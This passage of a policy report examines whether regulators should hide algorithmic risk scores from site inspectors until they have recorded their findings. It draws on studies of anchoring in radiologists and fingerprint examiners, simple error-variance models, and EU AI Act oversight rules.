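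The case for forcing people to think depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on half the questions and people had behaved in the same way, they would have answered about 47 per cent correctly with a forcing design, 44 per cent with no AI and 40 per cent with the AI's answer shown at once. A high risk score is a less reliable guide to a single site than this AI was to a meal. Even among the 99 Chicago restaurants that the model ranked so highly because of a strict previous inspector, fewer than half had a critical violation recorded at the next visit, so an inspector who read "high risk" as "in violation" would often be wrong.

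Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their results don't show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than just waiting for it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. On some measures, only participants who enjoy demanding mental work clearly benefited.

Professionals may react differently from online workers because they have settled ways of reaching a decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, recruited 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output.

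Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 per cent of findings when they saw its output at once and on 89 per cent when they decided before seeing it. The difference is small partly because most findings were absent and everyone agreed that they were. Where the AI flagged a finding as present, 71 per cent of the radiologists who saw the flag at once agreed, compared with 65 per cent of those who decided first.

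Fogliato and colleagues also found a way to separate anchoring from a reasonable use of information. The AI gave each finding a confidence level and flagged it at 60 per cent or more. A finding at 61 per cent is barely more likely to be real than one at 59 per cent, so a sharp jump in diagnoses at that point is hard to justify by the evidence. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output at once and 11 points among those who decided first. The second group rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the output, so their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings just above and just below the threshold. That leaves about 13 points as the effect of the flag itself.

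Yet the radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output were no more accurate than those who saw it at once. They judged 90 per cent of findings correctly, against 91 per cent for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone was correct on 94 per cent. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, those who decided first did better when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) but worse when it was right (94 against 96 per cent), which was much more often the case.

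The radiologists seem to have anchored on their own first answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional findings, and only about 5 per cent of those on which they disagreed with the AI. For these professionals, delaying the prediction had almost the same effect as never showing it. They also found the AI less useful. Deciding first took no extra time, however, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray.

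Fogliato and colleagues had only 19 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and others with lay participants found no difference in anchoring or accuracy. The AI systems in all three experiments are now old, and ignoring the prediction of a more accurate model would reduce accuracy more.

A system could also use a person's first judgement to determine whether to show the prediction. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested such a design on estimates of defendants' risk. One version showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was closer to the true outcome than the person's own. A regulator could not do that because it would not know the outcome in advance. It could instead show the score only when the inspector's findings seem to conflict with it, but inspectors would soon learn to treat any score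 they see as a prompt to recheck their findings.

### Changing the machine's output

Researchers can also alter a machine's output and see whether people's answers change. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, most similar first. An examiner then compares each one with the print from the scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 qualified examiners such lists as part of their normal casework, without telling them they were in an experiment. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in the main part of the study.

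Some of the lists contained the true match, which Dror and Wertheim had placed at or near the top or the bottom. Examiners missed it 26 per cent of the time whether it was at the very top or the very bottom, and slightly more often in between. Overall, its position made no statistically significant difference. But examiners spent longest on the candidate at the top, and when they made a quick comparison, they were more likely to miss a match lower down. The abstract of the published version, on the National Institute of Justice website, reports that position affected missed matches, without this qualification.

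Examiners also wrongly declared 49 matches, mostly with candidates at the top of the list, though up to 37 of these may have been slips with the mouse. In the longer lists that contained the true match, all four false matches were with prints above it. These errors could reflect either a bias towards the top of the list or the prints' resemblance to the mark. Dror and Wertheim seem to have moved only the true match, so the other prints at the top were the ones the software rated most similar to the mark.

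In a further experiment, Dror and Wertheim left the order alone and stretched or compressed the scores beside the candidates. This had no effect on the examiners. A regulator that hides the number but lets inspectors see the ranked list may therefore be hiding the less influential of the two. Chicago's schedule had this weakness, and Boston's shuffled list did not. (Changing the spread of the scores is a mild test, however. Examiners might have reacted if a poor candidate had been given a very high score.)

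False information from people can have a stronger effect. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that they had matched in earlier casework, but led them to believe that the prints came from the FBI's mistaken identification of the Madrid train bomber. According to the British Psychological Society, only one expert still declared a match, three said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

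*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes another experiment, in which examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements of the same evidence after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. A risk score would probably have a smaller effect, because "he confessed" is a much stronger hint than "this restaurant is in the top tenth for risk".

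### Linear sequential unmasking

The Madrid error also helped to promote the linear approach, the most developed form of delayed disclosure. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the bombing to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who was not involved. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that official investigators blamed the mistake partly on circular reasoning, and that the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on the linear approach. In circular reasoning, an examiner who has already studied the suspect's clear print starts to see its details in the blurred mark from the scene.

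Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by fixing the order in which an expert receives information. The examiner studies the trace, which is the evidence from the scene, and records what it shows before learning anything that might suggest an answer. The table lists the steps for a fingerprint examiner and how an inspectorate might adapt them.

| Step | Fingerprint examiner | Site inspector |
|---|---|---|
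| Examine the trace | Studies the mark from the scene without seeing a suspect's print | Inspects the site without knowing the score |
| Record | Notes the details she can see and how clear they are | Submits her findings, measurements and a list of what she checked |
| Reveal context | Opens the suspect's print and compares it with the mark | Sees the score |
| Log any revision | Keeps the first notes and records each change with a reason | Keeps the first findings and records separately what she found on a second look |

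An expanded version covers other kinds of expert and more than one piece of context. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) gives three criteria for ordering the information, under which the expert should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant to her task. A handwriting expert studies the disputed document before the suspect's handwriting, and a forensic pathologist examines the body before considering other information. Information irrelevant to the task stays hidden throughout.

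Under these criteria, an inspector would see the score last. A complaint about mice would also bias her, but it would help her decide where to look, so an inspectorate might reveal it earlier, perhaps after she has looked around the kitchen.

Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate, since the prints are more likely to match if a suspect has confessed. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect verdicts. An examiner who has seen photographs of a murder victim may accept a weaker resemblance as a match. In Thompson's model, lowering the threshold for a match even slightly can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

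Thompson's reply concerns information that is irrelevant to the examiner's task. A risk score is relevant to whether a site is in violation, so his model is not a reason to hide the score permanently. It is a better argument for having the inspector record a reading of the evidence before seeing the score, so that whoever makes the final decision knows how the inspector read the evidence without it.

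Most of the evidence for the procedure shows only that there is a problem to solve. Experiments with false confessions and alibis show that context can change experts' judgements, but they don't test whether experts who follow the full sequence make fewer mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues came closer to testing this by having radiologists record a judgement before they saw the AI's output, then letting them revise it. This kept the AI's output from influencing the first judgement, but it did not make the final diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists hardly ever used what they learned in the later step. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal led to a better outcome.

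A written record of the expert's judgment before she sees the score is useful even if she never revises it. A supervisor can use it to find cases where the expert and the machine disagreed and send those cases to someone else. It also gives analysts a label that the score could not have influenced.

### What carries over to site inspection

The evidence in these experiments was fixed, so they mostly leave out the search for it, where a visible score might do the most lasting harm. But expectations seem to affect the search as well as the judgement. The fingerprint examiners spent more time on the top candidate, although their instructions were to compare every print on the list. *Justice at Risk?* (2025), a study of how information about the risk of reoffending affects judgements of guilt, cites an experiment in which crime scene investigators secured traces differently depending on whether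 they had been told beforehand that the case was a suicide or a violent death. The customs inspectors in Madagascar scanned more shipments after reading a comment about the risk. None of these people, however, saw a risk score for a site.

Delayed disclosure should therefore protect against anchoring more in inspections than in radiology, because it keeps the score from influencing where inspectors look as well as how they interpret what they find. But a second look is harder to arrange. If the radiologists seldom revised a diagnosis when the X-ray was still on the screen, an inspector is unlikely to return to a site because the score conflicts with her report.

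Suppose that 400 of 1,000 high-scoring sites have a serious violation, and that inspectors who don't know the scores find the violations at 300 of them. They file 700 clean reports, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose they then see the scores but revisit only 5 per cent of the sites with clean reports, matching the rate at which the radiologists made revisions. That is 35 sites. If they choose these sites no better than chance, they will revisit about 5 of the 100 where they missed a violation, and the other 95 will go unnoticed. To benefit from the scores, an inspectorate would have to require the second look or send another inspector.

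The regulator could also reveal the score while the inspector is still on the premises. She would submit her findings on a tablet, see the score, and then have another twenty minutes to check what she had left out. The regulator would need to keep the results of this second look out of the model's labels. To measure what the score adds, it could ask inspectors to spend the same extra twenty minutes at randomly selected sites without seeing the score.

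An inspector who sees the score at the end of every visit will gradually learn what kind of kitchen gets a high one, an effect that short experiments can't detect. After a year she may be able to guess the score on arrival, and the barrier will do much less to keep it from influencing her search. The regulator could slow this learning by revealing scores only when there is a reason for a second look, or only at some randomly chosen sites.

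The participants also faced different pressures. In the experiment by Green and Chen, an online worker who wrongly went against the algorithm lost five cents at most, and the radiologists' errors in an experiment could not harm a dog. An inspector who fears blame could revise a clean report more often than the radiologists revised their diagnoses, but she would make some of those revisions to protect herself. The judge in Dane County, whose decisions had real consequences, moved towards the recommendation but did not become more accurate.

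## When withholding helps, what it costs and who oversees the model

People in the experiments shifted their judgments towards the predictions they saw, which made some people more accurate and others less. A simple model shows when to expect each result, and when a regulator would do better to withhold the score at first and use it later.

### How much weight a score deserves

Suppose an inspector rates kitchen hygiene on a numerical scale. Her ratings are right on average, but each one is a little too high or too low. The average of her squared errors is her error variance, A. The risk score, converted to the same scale, is also right on average and has error variance B. Her errors are unrelated to the score's.

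If she sees the score and gives it weight w, her rating becomes (1 − w) times her own judgement plus w times the score. Its error variance is (1 − w)²A + w²B, which is lowest when w = A/(A + B), so a less accurate score should get less weight. This variance is below A, the error variance of a blind finding, only when w is less than 2A/(A + B), twice the best weight. An inspector can therefore anchor on the score to some extent and still be more accurate than she would be without it.

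If A = 1 and B = 4, the score is much less accurate than the inspector, the best weight is 0.2 and the limit is 0.4. If she gives her judgement and the score equal weight (w = 0.5), her error variance is 1.25, compared with 1 if she never sees the score. If she records a blind finding and the agency then gives the score a weight of 0.2, the error variance falls to 0.8. She could reach 0.8 herself by using the same weight, so in this model the barrier helps only because the agency weighs the score better than she does.

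The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave the AI's figure a weight of about 0.44. An inspector who gave a risk score the same weight would benefit from seeing it only if its error variance was less than about 3.5 times her own. The error variance of a score based on last year's record and the weather could easily exceed that limit when the inspector has spent an hour in the kitchen.

The agency has to know A and B to choose the right weight, and it can estimate both. If two inspectors rate the same kitchens separately, the average squared difference between their ratings is 2A. The average squared difference between the score and one inspector's rating is A + B. Results of 2 and 5 would mean that A is 1 and B is 4. (If inspectors tend to make the same mistakes, this method makes them look more accurate than they are.)

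No safe rule lets an agency skip this work. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that a rule for combining two sets of predictions can't be reliable in every situation unless it in effect always follows the same set. They suggest that one party could still correct the other's obvious mistakes.

### When the inspector and the model share evidence

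An inspector and a model that both rely on last year's report will err in the same direction if the report was wrong. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) measure this overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. They assume that the person knows how accurate she and the model are, but treats the two as independent and so double counts the shared evidence.

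With A = 1, B = 4 and no other information about the kitchen, their formula gives an error variance of 0.8 + 0.32 × overlap. The table compares this with the best possible combination and with an inspector who splits the difference. A blind finding alone has an error variance of 1 in every row.

| Overlap | Best combination | Score treated as independent (w = 0.2) | Splitting the difference (w = 0.5) |
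|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

When the inspector already has half of the model's evidence, even a perfect combination of her finding and the score is barely more accurate than her finding alone. If she ignores the overlap and it exceeds 62.5 per cent, seeing the score makes her less accurate. An office that combined her blind finding with the score as if the two were independent would do equally badly.

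More generally, Amin and colleagues find that showing a prediction to such a person always helps when overlap is below a half. Above a half, a weak model does harm, and a model helps only if it is accurate enough. They also argue that overlap depends mainly on which data the model can use, so a better model built on the same data would have about the same overlap. A regulator could reduce overlap by using data that inspectors don't see, such as readings from fridge sensors. These results are theoretical, and they leave it to others to measure overlap in practice.

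Independent evidence is especially valuable when the problem is rare. In one example, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, but independent flags from both mean an 83 per cent chance. If the doctor copied the AI's flag, the chance would still be 6.5 per cent, although the file would show two flags.

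### What radiologists did with accurate predictions

Giving a prediction too much weight is only one way to misuse it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five specialists.

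Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. The predictions helped when they were highly certain and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made the predictions harmful. In the simple model, too, any weight between zero and the best weight reduces the error. But ignoring the shared evidence can make people less accurate. These radiologists had already studied 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension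 test, so brief training did not solve the problem.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen the prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely best, though this would change if radiologists learned to combine it correctly with their own information.

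A regulator can seldom leave the decision to the model, because a risk score contains no information about what is in the kitchen today. The closest it can come is to skip visits to low-scoring sites. But the regulator could apply the other part of the result by showing inspectors only the most confident scores. If inspectors knew this rule, they would infer from a missing score that the site's risk was in the middle range, which reveals less than "high risk" but still tells them something about the score.

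Combining the score with a blind finding afterwards also has a weakness. Agarwal and colleagues note that people may change what they report if they know a machine will combine it with a prediction. An inspector who expects the office to weaken her findings might exaggerate them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), also by Agarwal and Moehring, with Alexander Wolitzky, examines how to choose what an AI should disclose. According to Amin and colleagues, the paper avoids modelling how people reason. It assumes that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on the probability implied by the AI's signal. That assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence, as they would if an inspector had the site's file and the model was trained on such files.

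### When the score changes the search

So far the inspector's evidence has been fixed, but a model can also improve it by listing likely problems for her to check. Suppose the list lowers her own error variance from 1 to 0.7. If she also sees the score and averages it with her own estimate, her error variance is still about 1.18. Even with flawless evidence it would only fall to 1, because that much comes from the score's errors. If she gets the list without the score, her error variance is 0.7, and the agency can reduce it to about 0.6 by adding the score afterwards, provided the list hasn't led her to share the model's errors.

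Advice about where to look can also do harm, even to someone with no biases. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who knows exactly how reliable the advice is but must spend effort to gather evidence. If only two conditions are possible, such as clean and dirty, advice never makes her decisions worse on average. Low scores could still lead inspectors to miss violations, provided better decisions at other sites outweigh those misses. The inspectors in the earlier example may also have trusted low scores too much, which the person in the model never does.

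With three possible conditions, advice can make an inspector confident enough to stop searching when more evidence would have been valuable. With four, it can also draw her attention from a high-stakes distinction to a lower-stakes one. For example, an inspector who expects mice might spend her visit looking for droppings and never check whether the chicken is cooked through.

Chen and colleagues also show that when some advice is harmful, making it more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better. A regulator that has found it harmful to show inspectors one version of a score therefore can't assume that a slightly more informative version will be safer.

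### What withholding costs

The most obvious drawback of withholding scores is that inspectors allocate their time less well. Suppose there are 100 high-scoring sites, of which 30 have a serious violation, and 100 low-scoring sites, of which 10 do. Each hour at a site gives an inspector a 60 per cent chance of finding a violation she hasn't found yet, and the regulator has 300 hours.

| How inspectors divide the time | Found at high-scoring sites | Found at low-scoring sites | Total found |
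|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours at every site | 22 of 30 | 7 or 8 of 10 | About 30 |
| 2 hours at high-scoring sites, 1 hour at low-scoring ones | 25 of 30 | 6 of 10 | About 31 |

Here, withholding the score means that inspectors miss about one more violation in 200 visits. The loss would be greater if the score separated good and bad sites more sharply, or if the missed violations were more dangerous than average. The scheduler could set the length of each visit without explaining it, but inspectors could then infer a high score from a two-hour slot. Giving long slots to some low-scoring sites at random would hide the score but use up some of the time saved.

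An inspector should always receive the facts she needs for her own safety, even when the score is withheld. If the owner threatened a previous inspector, or the building contains asbestos, she has to know before she arrives, even though she might infer something about the score from the warning. The regulator can limit how much these warnings reveal about the score by issuing them for every site where such a fact is on record, including control cases.

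The regulator can treat specialist preparation the same way. A plant with ammonia refrigeration needs an inspector who understands those systems and has the right equipment. If the regulator assigns specialists by type of plant instead of by score, the assignment tells inspectors only what they could already learn from the plant's description.

A regulator could also give inspectors topics to check without giving them a score, since specific facts helped customs inspectors in Madagascar more than general warnings did. To make the score harder to infer, the regulator could name three topics at every site, one from the model and two picked at random. If inspectors found problems in 15 per cent of the model's topics and 10 per cent of the random ones, the regulator would have evidence that the model's topics were useful.

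The two random topics would take up some of each visit. Inspectors would still need a short list of checks to make at every site, so that focusing on the named topics didn't cause them to overlook an important hazard the model had missed.

### Correcting a model that inspectors never see

Allegheny County's call screeners noticed some of the wrong scores because they could compare them with each family's history. An inspector who never sees the score can't do this. She may know that a restaurant has a new owner, but not that the model still counts the previous owner's violations against it.

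The inspector can still report errors in the file, and the office can check whether they affected the score. The office can also compare scores with the findings of inspectors who haven't seen them. One disagreement proves little, because a site with a 30 per cent chance of a violation will be clean seven times out of ten. But if inspectors visit 200 such sites and record violations at 25 instead of the expected 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the scores are too high or the inspectors are missing many violations. DWP used group figures like these to find its model's weakness with older claimants.

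A review can bring back the feedback loop that the barrier was meant to prevent. In the street-number example, inspectors who didn't know which restaurants the useless model had flagged found 120 of the 200 violations in each group, flagged and unflagged. Suppose the office then sends a second inspector to every flagged restaurant with a clean report, and she finds 48 of the 80 missed violations. The records would show 168 violations at flagged restaurants and 120 at the others, so the model would appear to work. The office should recheck the same share of clean reports in both groups, or keep the second inspector's findings out of the labels.

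### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

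Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count. A model for choosing which restaurants to inspect probably would not, because the list doesn't include food inspection. The education entry covers systems that assess or admit students, which doesn't obviously extend to ranking schools. Child protection is harder to place because whether it's covered depends on what counts as an essential public service. The Act doesn't govern the British and American agencies' use of their models at home.

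An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

An inspector who can't see a score can't interpret or override it, so she can't be the overseer that Article 14 describes. But the article doesn't seem to require everyone in the process to be one. An agency could probably comply by giving that role to someone who sees the scores before the visits and can cancel a selection. Withholding the score from the inspector would then be a stronger measure against her automation bias than making her aware of it.

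### Why a human in the process may not be enough

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from a bad algorithm.

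An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve whatever the system recommends. Discretion often fails because people are poor at judging which recommendations are wrong. Police officers using live facial recognition in London judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. The policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement don't define it. In the research Green cites, automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system, which is a reason to doubt that awareness of the bias, as in Article 14, will reduce it much by itself.

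His second objection is that these policies make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing and upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does.

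Some of the evidence is more favourable to human judgement. Green himself mentions that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many wrong scores. Much of his evidence also concerns people who see a recommendation and must decide whether to follow it. A blind inspector sees no recommendation, so Green's first objection applies less to her.

His second objection still applies. An agency's claim that a human always makes the decision may be true of the fine or refusal but not of the selection. A blind reviewer can reject a bad case without checking whether the model should have selected it. The barrier can also give false reassurance if the agency never tests it.

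Green proposes that the agency justify the algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that staff make better decisions with it, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. A regulator could likewise run a trial comparing visible and hidden scores before choosing a design for its barrier.

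### Who should hold the score

| Role | Access to the score | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Full | Answers for the model and can withdraw it |
| Scheduler | Scores of sites due for a visit | Chooses sites and dates, and can reject a selection that looks wrong |
| Inspector | None until she has recorded her findings, if ever | Gathers evidence and reports errors in the file |
| Reviewer of disagreements | After reading the inspector's report | Compares findings with scores and orders second visits |
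| Access auditor | The access log only | Checks who opened which scores, and when |

Ofsted's notes lacked a rule to keep people who had seen a school's score from inspecting that school. The auditor can enforce such a rule by matching the access log against the list of inspections. She should not report to the scheduler, because she has to check the scheduler's access too. A small regulator may not have enough staff for all five roles, but software could plan the visits without showing anyone the scores, and a neighbouring authority could audit the log.

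The model owner's role matters most when something goes wrong. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) asks public bodies to name a senior person accountable for each tool and to publish this alongside a description of it. That makes it harder to blame an inspector for a faulty selection based on scores she couldn't see. The standard doesn't require separating the people who know the scores from those who inspect.

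### What the inspected party may learn

A business or family may want to know its score, and agencies often refuse because people could use the information to avoid detection. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should not simply accept this reason. An agency acts on the public's behalf but has interests of its own, and secrecy can hide a poor model. They would require the agency to defend its claim, especially if the model is less accurate for some groups than for others.

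They also distinguish between undeserved advantages and real improvement. The regulator wants a restaurant to repair its fridge because faulty fridges raise the score, but not to change its registered name to lose its record. An agency could therefore tell businesses that faulty fridges raise the score without disclosing how it matches names.

Different audiences can receive different information. Cofone and Strandburg suggest, for example, publishing error rates while showing the code only to regulators. Under the UK standard, a partly redacted public record is also preferable to none. But the record covers the tool as a whole, so a claimant can't use it to find out why the model picked her.

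Telling someone her risk score might not help her much. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who learns her score is 0.73 still can't check whether it is right. He examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart coded all the cases himself and warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and get access to evidence, so it doesn't show that access helps people win.

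Stewart proposes letting people test the system with changed inputs. A restaurant owner could ask whether the model would still have selected her without a violation overturned on appeal. She would get a yes or no answer, which would not reveal the rest of the model. Repeated questions could help a fraudster work out how to avoid selection, so where the risks are high, he would channel requests through licensed representatives.

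As in Allegheny County, an agency that keeps the score from its inspectors can safely disclose it only after the findings are on record, which is too late for the restaurant owner to prevent the visit. But if the inspector didn't know the score, the owner can contest the citation using only the evidence from the kitchen, and needs the score only to challenge the decision to inspect her restaurant. An appeal panel can assess the kitchen evidence before it sees the score. If the inspector knew the score, the owner has a stronger claim to see it, because it may have influenced the finding against her.
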